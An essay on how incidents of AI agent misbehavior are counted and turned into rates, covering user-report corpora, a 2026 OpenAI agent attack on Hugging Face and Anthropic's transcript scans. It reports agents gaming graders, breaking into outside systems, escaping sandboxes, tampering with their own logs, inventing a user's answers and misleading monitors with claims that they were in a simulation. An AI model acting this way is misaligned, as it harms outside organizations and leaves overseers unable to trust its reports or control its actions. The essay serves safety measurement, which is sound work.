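Only 217 reports have the label "reward hacking", although the whole project is named after it. The project's essay, also titled *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, applies the term to the whole corpus. It argues that training rewards models for satisfying graders, so they learn to fake success or to finish a task by overriding safeguards. The number of reward hacks is therefore 217 by the label or 3,607 by the essay's definition, a 17-fold difference. The broader count also depends on a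 theory about causes that a user's complaint can't confirm, since an agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misread its name.

The confidence cutoff should remove many bad labels. If the model's confidence were accurate, no more than about 360 of the published reports would be mislabeled. But a language model can be confidently mistaken, and a kappa between the model and human coders would be better evidence of accuracy. The cutoff may also exclude short, vague complaints more often than long, clear ones. If users started writing more detailed reports, the count could rise even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

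### The 43% in "other misalignment"

The residual class, "other misalignment", contains 43% of reports, which suggests that the named categories miss much of what users complain about. Some of these 1,555 reports may also have a more specific label. The table contains 3,347 specific labels, and if every report has at least one label, the 2,052 reports outside the residual class have at least 2,052 of them. That leaves at most 1,295 for the reports inside it, so at least 260 of those reports, and possibly all 1,555, are labeled only "other misalignment".

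A missing category may be part of the explanation. The project's essay describes two main complaints, that agents do too much and that they only appear to have done the work. The scheme has "overeagerness" for the first complaint, but the closest labels for the second, "metric spoofing" and "test tampering", are much narrower. Cases where an agent says it has finished when it hasn't may therefore end up in the residual class.

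Other schemes divide such cases more finely. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) has separate categories for ignoring a user's explicit constraint, hiding a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and giving an explanation that contradicts the code. Recoding a random sample of 200 residual reports with these categories would let us estimate what share of the residual reports they cover.

Until then, "other misalignment" can't have a useful base rate, because adding a label, such as one for false claims of success, could suddenly shrink the class.

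### Popular tools and prolific users

The number of complaints about a tool depends on how many people use it and where they complain. Suppose tool A has 10 million sessions a month and misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000, while tool B has 1 million sessions and misbehaves in 1 of every 2,000. That makes 1,000 events for A and 500 for B. If A's users report faults on a public GitHub page and B's users mostly email the company, perhaps 2% of A's events and 0.2% of B's become public. The corpus would then have 20 complaints about A and 1 about B, although B misbehaves five times as often per session.

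A popular tool can also dominate the categories. If that tool's typical fault is deleting files, "destructive actions" will look like a common failure of agents in general. Readers can't correct for this because the project doesn't break down its published totals by tool. If the project counts each report separately, one faulty update could add a hundred complaints to the totals.

A single user can distort the figures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the AI research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, in 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset. One user accounted for almost half of these cases, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules about code review that the agents could break.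 The researchers noticed this concentration because they had the sessions themselves, including those without misbehavior.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) try to correct for changes in how much people post. They searched X for screenshots and links that showed AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users didn't want, or behaving in related ways. From more than 183,420 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, after merging duplicates and dropping reports that scored below 5 out of 9 on their rubric.

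Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. That makes it harder to attribute the whole rise to public interest, but the number of posts is a poor measure of how much people used agents. If agent use had tripled by March, and discussion had risen for unrelated reasons, incidents per session would have risen by only about 60%.

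### An agent that invented its user's answers

METR and the user-report project could treat one session in the Transluce study quite differently. A user started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers in a file for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back with an empty answer. Each time, the agent reasoned that the user had chosen a particular option. It saved the invented decisions and presented a summary of them. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted making them up, and the file was soon gone from the project.

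Whether METR included this case would depend mainly on whether the agent knew that the user had not selected the options. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had selected each one, so one grader might decide that it believed this and leave the case out. Another might include it, thinking that nobody could honestly get sixteen specific answers from empty replies. If METR included the case, it would probably score low on overreach, because writing the file was the agent's job, and low on deception, because the user noticed the problem at once and the empty replies were in the log.

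Reward Hacking in the Wild would include the case only if the user complained on one of the sites it searches. Its model could classify the case without determining what the agent knew, but there is no label for invented answers, so the most likely label is "other misalignment". The severity would be "negligible" or "minor" because the user lost only a little time.

Transluce rated the session "severe". Its rubric allows that rating when an agent's conduct is flagrant, even if the consequences are slight. The same event could therefore be rated severe in one collection and negligible in another, and be left out of METR's.

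### Conduct or harm

A collection of harms would probably exclude this session and much of the user-report corpus. The project rates 1,468 of its reports (41%) as negligible, meaning no real damage, and 1,373 (38%) as minor, meaning a loss the user could recover from. It rates 618 (17%) as significant and 121 (3%) as severe, and 27 have no rating. People are more likely to complain when something has gone badly wrong, so the share of all misbehavior that does no real damage is probably higher than 41%.

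Conduct classes include these cases, which makes changes in an agent's behavior much easier to detect. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in one of every 1,000 runs, and one in 100 of those deletions causes a lasting loss (again with invented numbers). In 100,000 runs, we would expect 100 deletions but only one loss. If the developer halved the rate of deletions, the drop from 100 to 50 would be obvious. Expected losses would fall from 1 to 0.5, and seeing no losses in 100,000 runs would be unsurprising at either rate.

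A count of harms also depends on things other than the agent. Without backups, Baude would have lost much more from the same act. If more people kept backups, the harm rate would fall even if agents deleted as many files.

Harm classes have the advantage of requiring fewer judgments about what the agent knew or intended. A company can tell that its database is gone without reading the agent's reasoning, which might be unreliable. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list "unfaithful reasoning", a mismatch between a model's true reasoning and what it writes down, among the behaviors that researchers have observed in experiments. METR's "knowingly" test is therefore difficult for two coders to apply in the same way, particularly when a public document describes the incident only briefly.

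Conduct can also be classified without judging intent. In its work on cheating in evaluations, NIST, the US standards institute, does not try to determine whether a model understood that it was violating a task's implicit expectations. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) likewise defines misbehavior by coding agents by which boundaries their actions cross when they edit code, handle files or interact with the system. It reports that a set of guidelines and tools reduced average misbehavior by up to 52% without hurting task performance, an improvement that might not have shown up in a count limited to serious harms.

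Transluce's definition of "overselling" also doesn't depend on intent. An agent oversells if a user who read only its messages would get a false picture of the work, when the agent had the accurate one in its own logs or reasoning. For monitor evasion, a language model judge checks whether the user gave informed permission. A user who says "commit this" hasn't authorized the agent to skip the tests, but a user who says "yes" right after the agent proposes skipping them has.

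Whether the user permitted an action can still be ambiguous. In one session, an agent repeatedly overrode the protection on a project's main branch, and the user kept asking it to commit more changes. The user may have objected, not noticed, or found the shortcut convenient. This ambiguity is a weakness of conduct classes, but a narrower problem than working out what an agent knew. A developer could reduce it by having agents ask before they bypass a check.

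For the numerator of a base rate, I would therefore count specific acts the agent took without permission, and record harm and apparent intent in separate fields.

The severity rating in the Transluce study shows why conduct and consequences should be recorded in separate fields. A session counts as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, so the 1.9% figure includes both agents that put unreviewed code into live products and agents that blatantly broke a rule but did no damage. The judge already assesses both, so separate fields would let readers calculate a rate for each from the same sessions.

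## The attack on Hugging Face and the unit of counting

Recording conduct and harm in separate fields doesn't determine how many events occurred. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack counts as one event, about 700 events or nearly a million, depending on the unit of counting.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The agents it tested ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages, and many used these to look for ways to fool the program that graded the test. Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for clues about how the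 grader worked. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers (server processes) that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own agents on July 21.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. The attack was agent misbehavior because the agents described it in their reasoning as outside their tasks and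 no outsider had prompted them to carry it out.

### Five counting units

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* treats the attack as one incident with 12 reports. Its editor's notes add that the agents created nearly one million shortened web links for the attack between July 9 and July 13. The table lists other possible units. Its rates assume that "tens of thousands" of agents means between 20,000 and 100,000.

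| Unit | Count | Matching exposure | Possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 1 | Comparable batches of tests | Unknown, because OpenAI has not published the number of batches |
| Agent | About 700 attacking | All agents launched | 0.7% to 3.5% |
| Run | About 700, since each transcript covers one agent's run | All runs, or only those already on the board | 0.7% to 3.5%, or over 90% |
| Victim | 1 to 4 | Organizations the agents could have reached | None, because nobody can say how many there were |
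| Harmful action | 4 repositories, 41 workers or nearly 1 million links | All actions in all runs | Unknown, because the total is not public |

The figure of over 90% comes from 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, nearly all of which quickly joined in. Both rates are correct. The lower one is the chance that an agent launched on this test ended up attacking Hugging Face, while the higher one is the chance that an agent already on the board joined an attack once it was under way. The higher rate is a better measure of the danger of letting agents communicate.

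The number of victims depends on who counts as one. Besides Hugging Face, the agents broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they stored files in someone's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI's own research systems were a fourth target. The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties, although it files a news story about Modal's customer under the same incident number. Modal says that its platform was not compromised, so counting companies and counting customers would give different totals even for this one break-in.

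Harmful actions are harder still to count. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board, about 17 times the number of messages and files they report. They looked for agents that had tampered with the record of their own actions, and found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%). At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in such tampering. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included other ways of tampering with the grader. The language model that searched the transcripts missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. A rate per action would therefore need its own coding scheme and would rely on some logs that are partly false.

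Counting campaigns avoids these difficulties and fits how people respond, since OpenAI investigated the attack as a whole. But it gives an attack by 700 agents the same weight as a deletion by one agent. Each record also needs a separate field for the number of runs, so that readers can tell a rise in the number of attacks from a rise in their size.

### Why 700 agents are not 700 trials

If 700 out of 20,000 agents attack, the standard formula gives a rate of 3.5% with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.2% to 3.8%. That narrow interval assumes the agents behaved independently, but they passed each other credentials, methods and assignments. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

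Statisticians correct for such dependence with the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

Here m is the number of agents in a cluster, such as all those that share a message board, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two agents in the same cluster. It is 0 if knowing what one agent did gives no information about the other, and 1 if they always do the same thing. The formula follows from the variance of a total, which is the sum of each agent's variance and the covariance of every ordered pair. A cluster has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times as large as a variance, so the variance of the total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent agents. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent agents that would give equally precise results.

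Even a weak correlation matters in a large cluster. If 1,000 agents share a board and ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. The 1,000 agents then provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

In an attack like this one, the correlation would be much stronger. Suppose that a developer runs 20 batches of 1,000 agents, each batch with its own message board (invented figures). In one batch 700 agents attack, and in the other 19 none do. The overall rate is again 3.5%. If we pick two agents from the same batch, both are attackers about 2.45% of the time, compared with 0.12% if they were independent. The correlation is the difference between these figures divided by the variance for one agent:

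**ρ = (0.0245 − 0.0012) / (0.035 × 0.965) ≈ 0.69**

The design effect is about 690, so the 20,000 agents provide about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the confidence interval runs from zero to about 10%. That interval is too narrow, because the approximation is inaccurate when only one batch is affected. An exact calculation for one affected batch in 20 gives an interval of about 0.1% to 25% for the true share of affected batches.

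Nobody can do this calculation for the real attack from public data. OpenAI launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of them joined the same board, so the batches were not separate clusters. We can't measure how much clusters vary from a single cluster. We can learn a lot from the 700 agents about how large this attack was, but almost nothing about how often such attacks occur, because the sample size for that question is closer to 1.

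The same correction applies when a search finds nothing. By the rule of three, if 10,000 independent transcripts contain no unauthorized deletions, the upper bound on the rate is 0.03%. If the transcripts came from 10 batches of 1,000 agents with a ρ of 0.05, they would count as only about 196 independent transcripts, and the upper bound would rise to 1.5%. The developer would have to get ρ from another test, because it can't be estimated from runs with no deletions.

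Keeping agents apart would lower the correlation, but probably not to zero. The agents on the board ran on two underlying models between them, and some had identical tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task, so a single fault in the test could push many isolated agents toward the same behavior.

The design effect widens the interval around a rate but doesn't change the rate, so it doesn't correct for the influence agents had on each other. An agent's chance of attacking Hugging Face depended on how many others were already doing it. A rate from a group of connected agents therefore doesn't apply to an agent that works alone, even if the rate is based on many runs.

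### Where the incident begins and ends

OpenAI's report covers more than the five days of the attack, and OpenAI makes its own decisions about what belongs to it.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How OpenAI places it |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Left each other notes during training, reached the internet and used Hugging Face credentials that they found in public | Earlier activity; no evidence that the Hugging Face activity on May 26 was connected |
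| June 26–July 5 | Took control of an internal software store during an ExploitGym run and overloaded it | An earlier event |
| July 8–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | The incident |
| July 9–19 | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | Outside the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face attack |

An internal team at OpenAI saw message board activity in May. On June 27, a security alert led responders to a message board in use during an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A database that merges everything into one incident records a single failure and leaves out at least two chances to prevent the attack. Recording the earlier events separately is more useful for estimating how often a warning comes before serious harm.

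Four rules could decide such cases, and each handles some of them badly.

Grouping events by common cause is attractive because engineers fix causes, but the number of incidents depends on how broadly the cause is described. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains the attack as models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That description would group the attack with a large share of all the misbehavior in this field, including an agent that cheats on a single coding test. Defining the cause narrowly, as a specific security hole, would instead split the attack into two incidents, even though both involved the same test, the same software and the same kind of agents. OpenAI closed the hole behind the June break-in on July 5 and 6, and the agents used a different one from July 8.

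Counting incidents by target is easier, because the victim usually knows what happened to it. But it would split the July attack into three or four incidents, one for each organization. It would also merge the attack with the activity in May, when agents in unrelated training runs used exposed Hugging Face credentials.

Two coders can apply a time window consistently. Suppose events belong to the same incident if they are no more than a fixed number of days apart. With a limit of 5 days, the dated events in OpenAI's report form four incidents. A limit of 7 days gives three, 14 days gives two, and 31 days gives one. Nothing about the agents makes one of these limits better than another. A short window would split a slow campaign into several incidents, and a long one would combine unrelated events at a company that runs many tests at once.

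The period an investigation covers can also limit what investigators see. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to June 26 to July 13, and nearly all of the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objects that the company gave the auditors only a single week of data, and cites new reporting and research that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Wijk and colleagues state that they did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Their figures of 1,200 and 700 agents therefore cover only the period they investigated, and a count for the whole summer could be larger.

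The most natural rule is probably to count a continuous causal chain as one incident, with each event helping to cause the next. OpenAI uses this rule to exclude the attacks on its own systems, which did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise. The exclusion is reasonable if the incident is defined by where it ended, but harder to defend if it is defined by where it began, because agents used the same outside account to store files for both attacks. The rule has to specify whether branches from the same starting point belong to the same incident.

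A chain can also be too long. On July 19, a different unreleased model regained administrator access to OpenAI's software store with material that earlier agents had left behind. That link is physical, and a coder could verify it. The link back to May is weaker. The agents that built the July message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. If training taught the model to look for such boards, the chain begins in May, but nobody has shown that training had this effect. Accepting links of this kind would eventually connect every incident involving a model to every later incident involving its successors.

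A workable compromise is to follow the chain only through links recorded in the logs, such as a message, a credential, a file or continued access, and to count branches as part of the same incident. Under this rule, the attacks on Hugging Face, Modal's customer and OpenAI's own systems from July 8 to July 19 are one incident. The June break-in is a separate incident unless an investigator finds that the July attacks used something from it. Recording cause, target and dates in separate fields would let analysts who prefer another rule regroup the records.

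The existing databases set the boundaries of an incident differently. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is a single record for "multiple cases" in which agents escaped, with Hugging Face and Modal as examples. The AI Incident Database's record centers on the attack on Hugging Face itself. Each record adds one to its database's total.

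In September, researchers published a detailed reconstruction of the attack, and the AI Incident Database added it to its existing record of the attack. This was right, because new evidence can show that a known incident was larger without creating a second incident. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites. The database counted all 53 as one new incident. It dated the incident September 2026, although OpenAI declined to say when its agents had posted the images. A chart of incidents by month would therefore show misbehavior in September that took place earlier.

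### "Two dozen" and "tens of thousands"

In late September 2026, two news reports a day apart gave very different impressions of how often agents had misbehaved.

Reuters reported on September 25 that OpenAI had so far identified about two dozen incidents in which its agents did something the company didn't want (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). The figure was one person's estimate as of mid-September, and it was still rising as OpenAI's teams read through the agents' logs. The article also gives a count of more than 15 incidents that had become public since July. OpenAI disclosed some of these, outside researchers disclosed others, and the Australian prime minister disclosed one. These public incidents are not simply a subset of the two dozen, because outsiders found some of them before OpenAI did.

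On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". The incidents included both successful and failed attempts, and most had caused no known harm in the real world. They came from both ordinary use and internal tests, including some in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehavior.

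The two figures are compatible, even though the larger is at least 400 times the smaller. The Axios figure covers two companies and has a much looser inclusion rule. It also uses a different counting unit, which the article doesn't state. Mills explains the total by noting that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of misbehavior adds up. That suggests a unit close to the run. Counted that way, the attack on Hugging Face would add about 700 to the total, whereas it presumably adds one to the Reuters figure. If all two dozen incidents had involved 700 agents each, they would amount to 16,800 runs, which is in the tens of thousands. Most were probably much smaller, so the inclusion rule must account for much of the difference.

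The Axios figure can't be converted into a rate, such as 4% for 20,000 incidents in 500,000 test runs, because some of the incidents happened outside the tests and nobody has published the number of runs that the companies searched. The article does include one rate. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. Those runs were deliberately adversarial, because the model could not complete the task without escaping. The 1.5% therefore can't be applied to other tests, let alone to ordinary work.

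Other counts from the same weeks used different units. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) counted the first reports that OpenAI published under a new disclosure framework. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) added four, including two that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months afterward. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) counted websites.

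OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts there, and that OpenAI calls the whole episode the "wiki incident". Depending on the unit, the episode counts as one incident, one website or about 17,000 posts.

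OpenAI also counts the organizations it has warned, which numbered over 100 by September 26 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes the inclusion rule. OpenAI starts with cases in which its models may have bypassed an organization's security controls, made an online service less available or otherwise negatively affected a website. These include what it calls "agent spam", meaning posts that someone else has to clean up. The rule covers suspected as well as confirmed cases, so a warning does not necessarily mean that a break-in occurred. One attack can also lead to several warnings, as the attack on Hugging Face did, and an organization affected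 repeatedly may be counted only once.

The growth in all of these totals doesn't show that the agents were getting worse. OpenAI was sending its warnings on a rolling basis and expected its review of past activity to take months, so the counts partly measured how quickly its staff worked. In the four-factor identity, the share of events detected and the share reported were both rising, while many of the events had happened months earlier. To make its two dozen incidents comparable with anything else, OpenAI would need to publish the number of runs involved in each one, the number of runs it searched, and the dates of those runs.

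## Anthropic's reviews of its own transcripts

Anthropic has published the number of runs it searched, which is missing from OpenAI's count of two dozen incidents. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, Anthropic began searching old transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 runs. A much wider search, reported in September, covered about 481 million transcripts and ended with four incidents.

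Without these searches, the incidents would probably have stayed unknown. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the fact. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations whose systems Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

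### Seven runs in 481 million

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, and Claude ended up attacking real organizations.

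One incident consisted of four runs of the same exercise, and in all four Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. The other three incidents were single runs. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed. In the other two, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into outsiders' systems.

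| | July review | September scan |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts searched | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Type of transcript | Cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet | Also many other tests, training runs and logs of helper agents |
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Runs involved | 6 | 7 |
| Runs involved per transcript searched | 4.3 per 100,000 | 1.5 per 100 million |

The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first, even though it includes the same six runs and one more. The difference comes almost entirely from its larger denominator. Most of the added transcripts probably contained no instruction to attack anything and no open connection, so an incident of this kind could not have happened in them.

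Anthropic ran the September scan in two stages. The first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second. The seven runs amount to about 1 in 1.3 million of the selected transcripts. That is closer to a rate per opportunity, but a transcript can contain a web address that the agent couldn't reach.

Even the 141,006 runs in the July review are too broad a denominator, because an incident could happen only if the connection was open. In three of the four incidents, the agent had also lost its intended target or failed to solve the exercise there. The July report doesn't give the number of runs that met these conditions.

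Transcripts also vary greatly in length. The seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run. A brief log from a helper agent counts as much in the denominator as the transcript of one of these runs.

The rate per transcript is the product of two quantities that need separate measurement:

**rate per transcript = share of transcripts with an opportunity × rate per opportunity**

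If opportunities are rare enough, an agent that misbehaves at every one of them will still have a tiny rate per transcript.

### The rate given an opportunity

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gives a direct estimate of the second quantity. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately left internet access on. It reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. It declared one security incident and cataloged 19 actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

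Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. That leaves one such run among the other 79. The 21% is about 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's July review. If the 43 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%. But they all used the same challenge, so they are weak evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave in a different one.

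The institute has also begun searching its older tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had scanned around 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages. Any incident rate from that search would be about a hundred times lower per message than per transcript.

Anthropic tried to measure the rate per opportunity in simulation. It built scenarios in which an automated auditor, run by a language model, creates a fictional environment and tries to provoke misbehavior. In one, the only way to capture the flag lies outside the permitted scope. A run counts if the agent takes at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In a second scenario, the agent can't finish an ordinary coding task without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment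 it works in. Anthropic reports these shares of runs:

| Model | Severely harmful action in capture the flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag figures come from 150 runs, enough to show that Mythos 5 is much worse than the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 but not enough to tell which of those two is worse. The ranking also depends on the scenario. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in a third of the capture-the-flag runs but didn't try to leave the sandbox in a second scenario, where Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to try. A third scenario imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of these eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus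 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs.

Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because the auditor keeps looking for ways to elicit harm. It also doesn't know how often real work presents an agent with an impossible task or unclear permissions. The simulation also complicates the results, because in every harmful capture-the-flag run the model had correctly written that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. The British test avoided this problem because it used the real internet. Its 21% rate is only about a quarter of Mythos 5's simulated rate, but the two tests used different challenges, so the size of the gap isn't very informative.

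These figures allow a rough estimate of how rare opportunities for harm were. If agents act harmfully in 20% to 80% of such opportunities, seven harmful runs imply about 9 to 35 opportunities among 481 million transcripts. The estimate assumes that the scan found every case, and it applies rates from some models to others. But it suggests that the rate per transcript is very low more because opportunities were scarce than because Claude showed restraint.

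Small changes in the situation can greatly alter the rate per opportunity. Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's transcript, with and without edits, from around the point where the model found the real company. In the unedited replays, the model engaged with the company's system about 69% of the time. That share fell to 23%, mostly through actions that only read data, when the system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when a message from the operator prohibited access. The internal research model also behaved very differently when its instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, giving up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Any report of a rate per opportunity therefore needs to describe what the agent was told and whether it could stop.

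### What the searches could miss

Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts for the July review, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The batch contained the January 2026 incident with the early version of Opus 4.6. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April.

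The July review never examined those transcripts, so a better monitor would not have helped. Omitting them made both the numerator and denominator of the July rate too small.

The September scan found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check on its sensitivity (the share of real incidents it detects). Four cases are a small test, though, and a scan that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Capture–recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two searches, would give 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, implying that no incidents remain undetected. But the two searches were not independent, because both relied on AI to look for signs of internet access and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the second search.

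More seriously, an agent's own reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested whether its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run, would have caught the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only around 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its environment was a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Without the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it.

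The share of events detected therefore depends partly on how agents explain themselves, so it can differ between models. If two models misbehaved equally often, the one with more persuasive excuses would appear safer. If the Claude model that reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts had the same weakness, the scan was most likely to miss cases resembling the Mythos 5 incident.

### False positives and the Rogan–Gladen correction

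A scan for rare events can also produce more false alarms than real detections, even when the monitor is very accurate. In an invented example, a developer scans 10 million transcripts, 100 of which contain a real event. A monitor that catches 80% of real events and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean transcripts would flag 80 real events and about 10,000 clean transcripts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
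|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No event | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,080 | 9,989,920 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags mark real events, so counting every flag as an event gives a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening, where a test for a disease also misses some patients and flags some healthy people. The share flagged is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the share of clean cases times the false positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives:

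**true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)**

In the example, this is (0.001008 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), or 0.00001, which is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

The correction works well for common conditions, but for rare events it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the developer estimates the false positive rate at 0.099% instead of the true 0.1%, the corrected rate more than doubles to about 2.3 in 100,000. If the estimate is 0.101%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring the false positive rate this precisely would take about 10,000 false alarms, which means checking about 10 million clean transcripts, as much work as the original scan.

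For rare events, reviewing every flag is much more practical. Once reviewers have removed the false alarms, the false positive rate is zero and the formula reduces to dividing the number of confirmed events by the sensitivity. In the example, 80 divided by 0.8 gives 100. Anthropic's second stage removed false alarms, but it needed to be extremely accurate. If it had wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 of the transcripts it received, people would have had to sort seven real cases from 920 false alarms.

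Reviewers can also dismiss real problems. Anthropic found that people checking its training environments had rejected some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Such errors lower the sensitivity of the whole process of flagging and human review.

The scan's sensitivity still has to be measured. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would be a poor way to do this because there are so many of them. If Anthropic read 10,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that its first stage did not flag and found no misbehavior, the 95% upper bound on missed events would still be about 140,000, by the rule of three. A better test would be to plant several hundred varied examples of misbehavior among the transcripts, including some with persuasive excuses, and count how many the scan finds.

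### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed within six weeks. In July, Anthropic judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, so it arguably had reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. By the end of August, Anthropic attributed the incidents to failures of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

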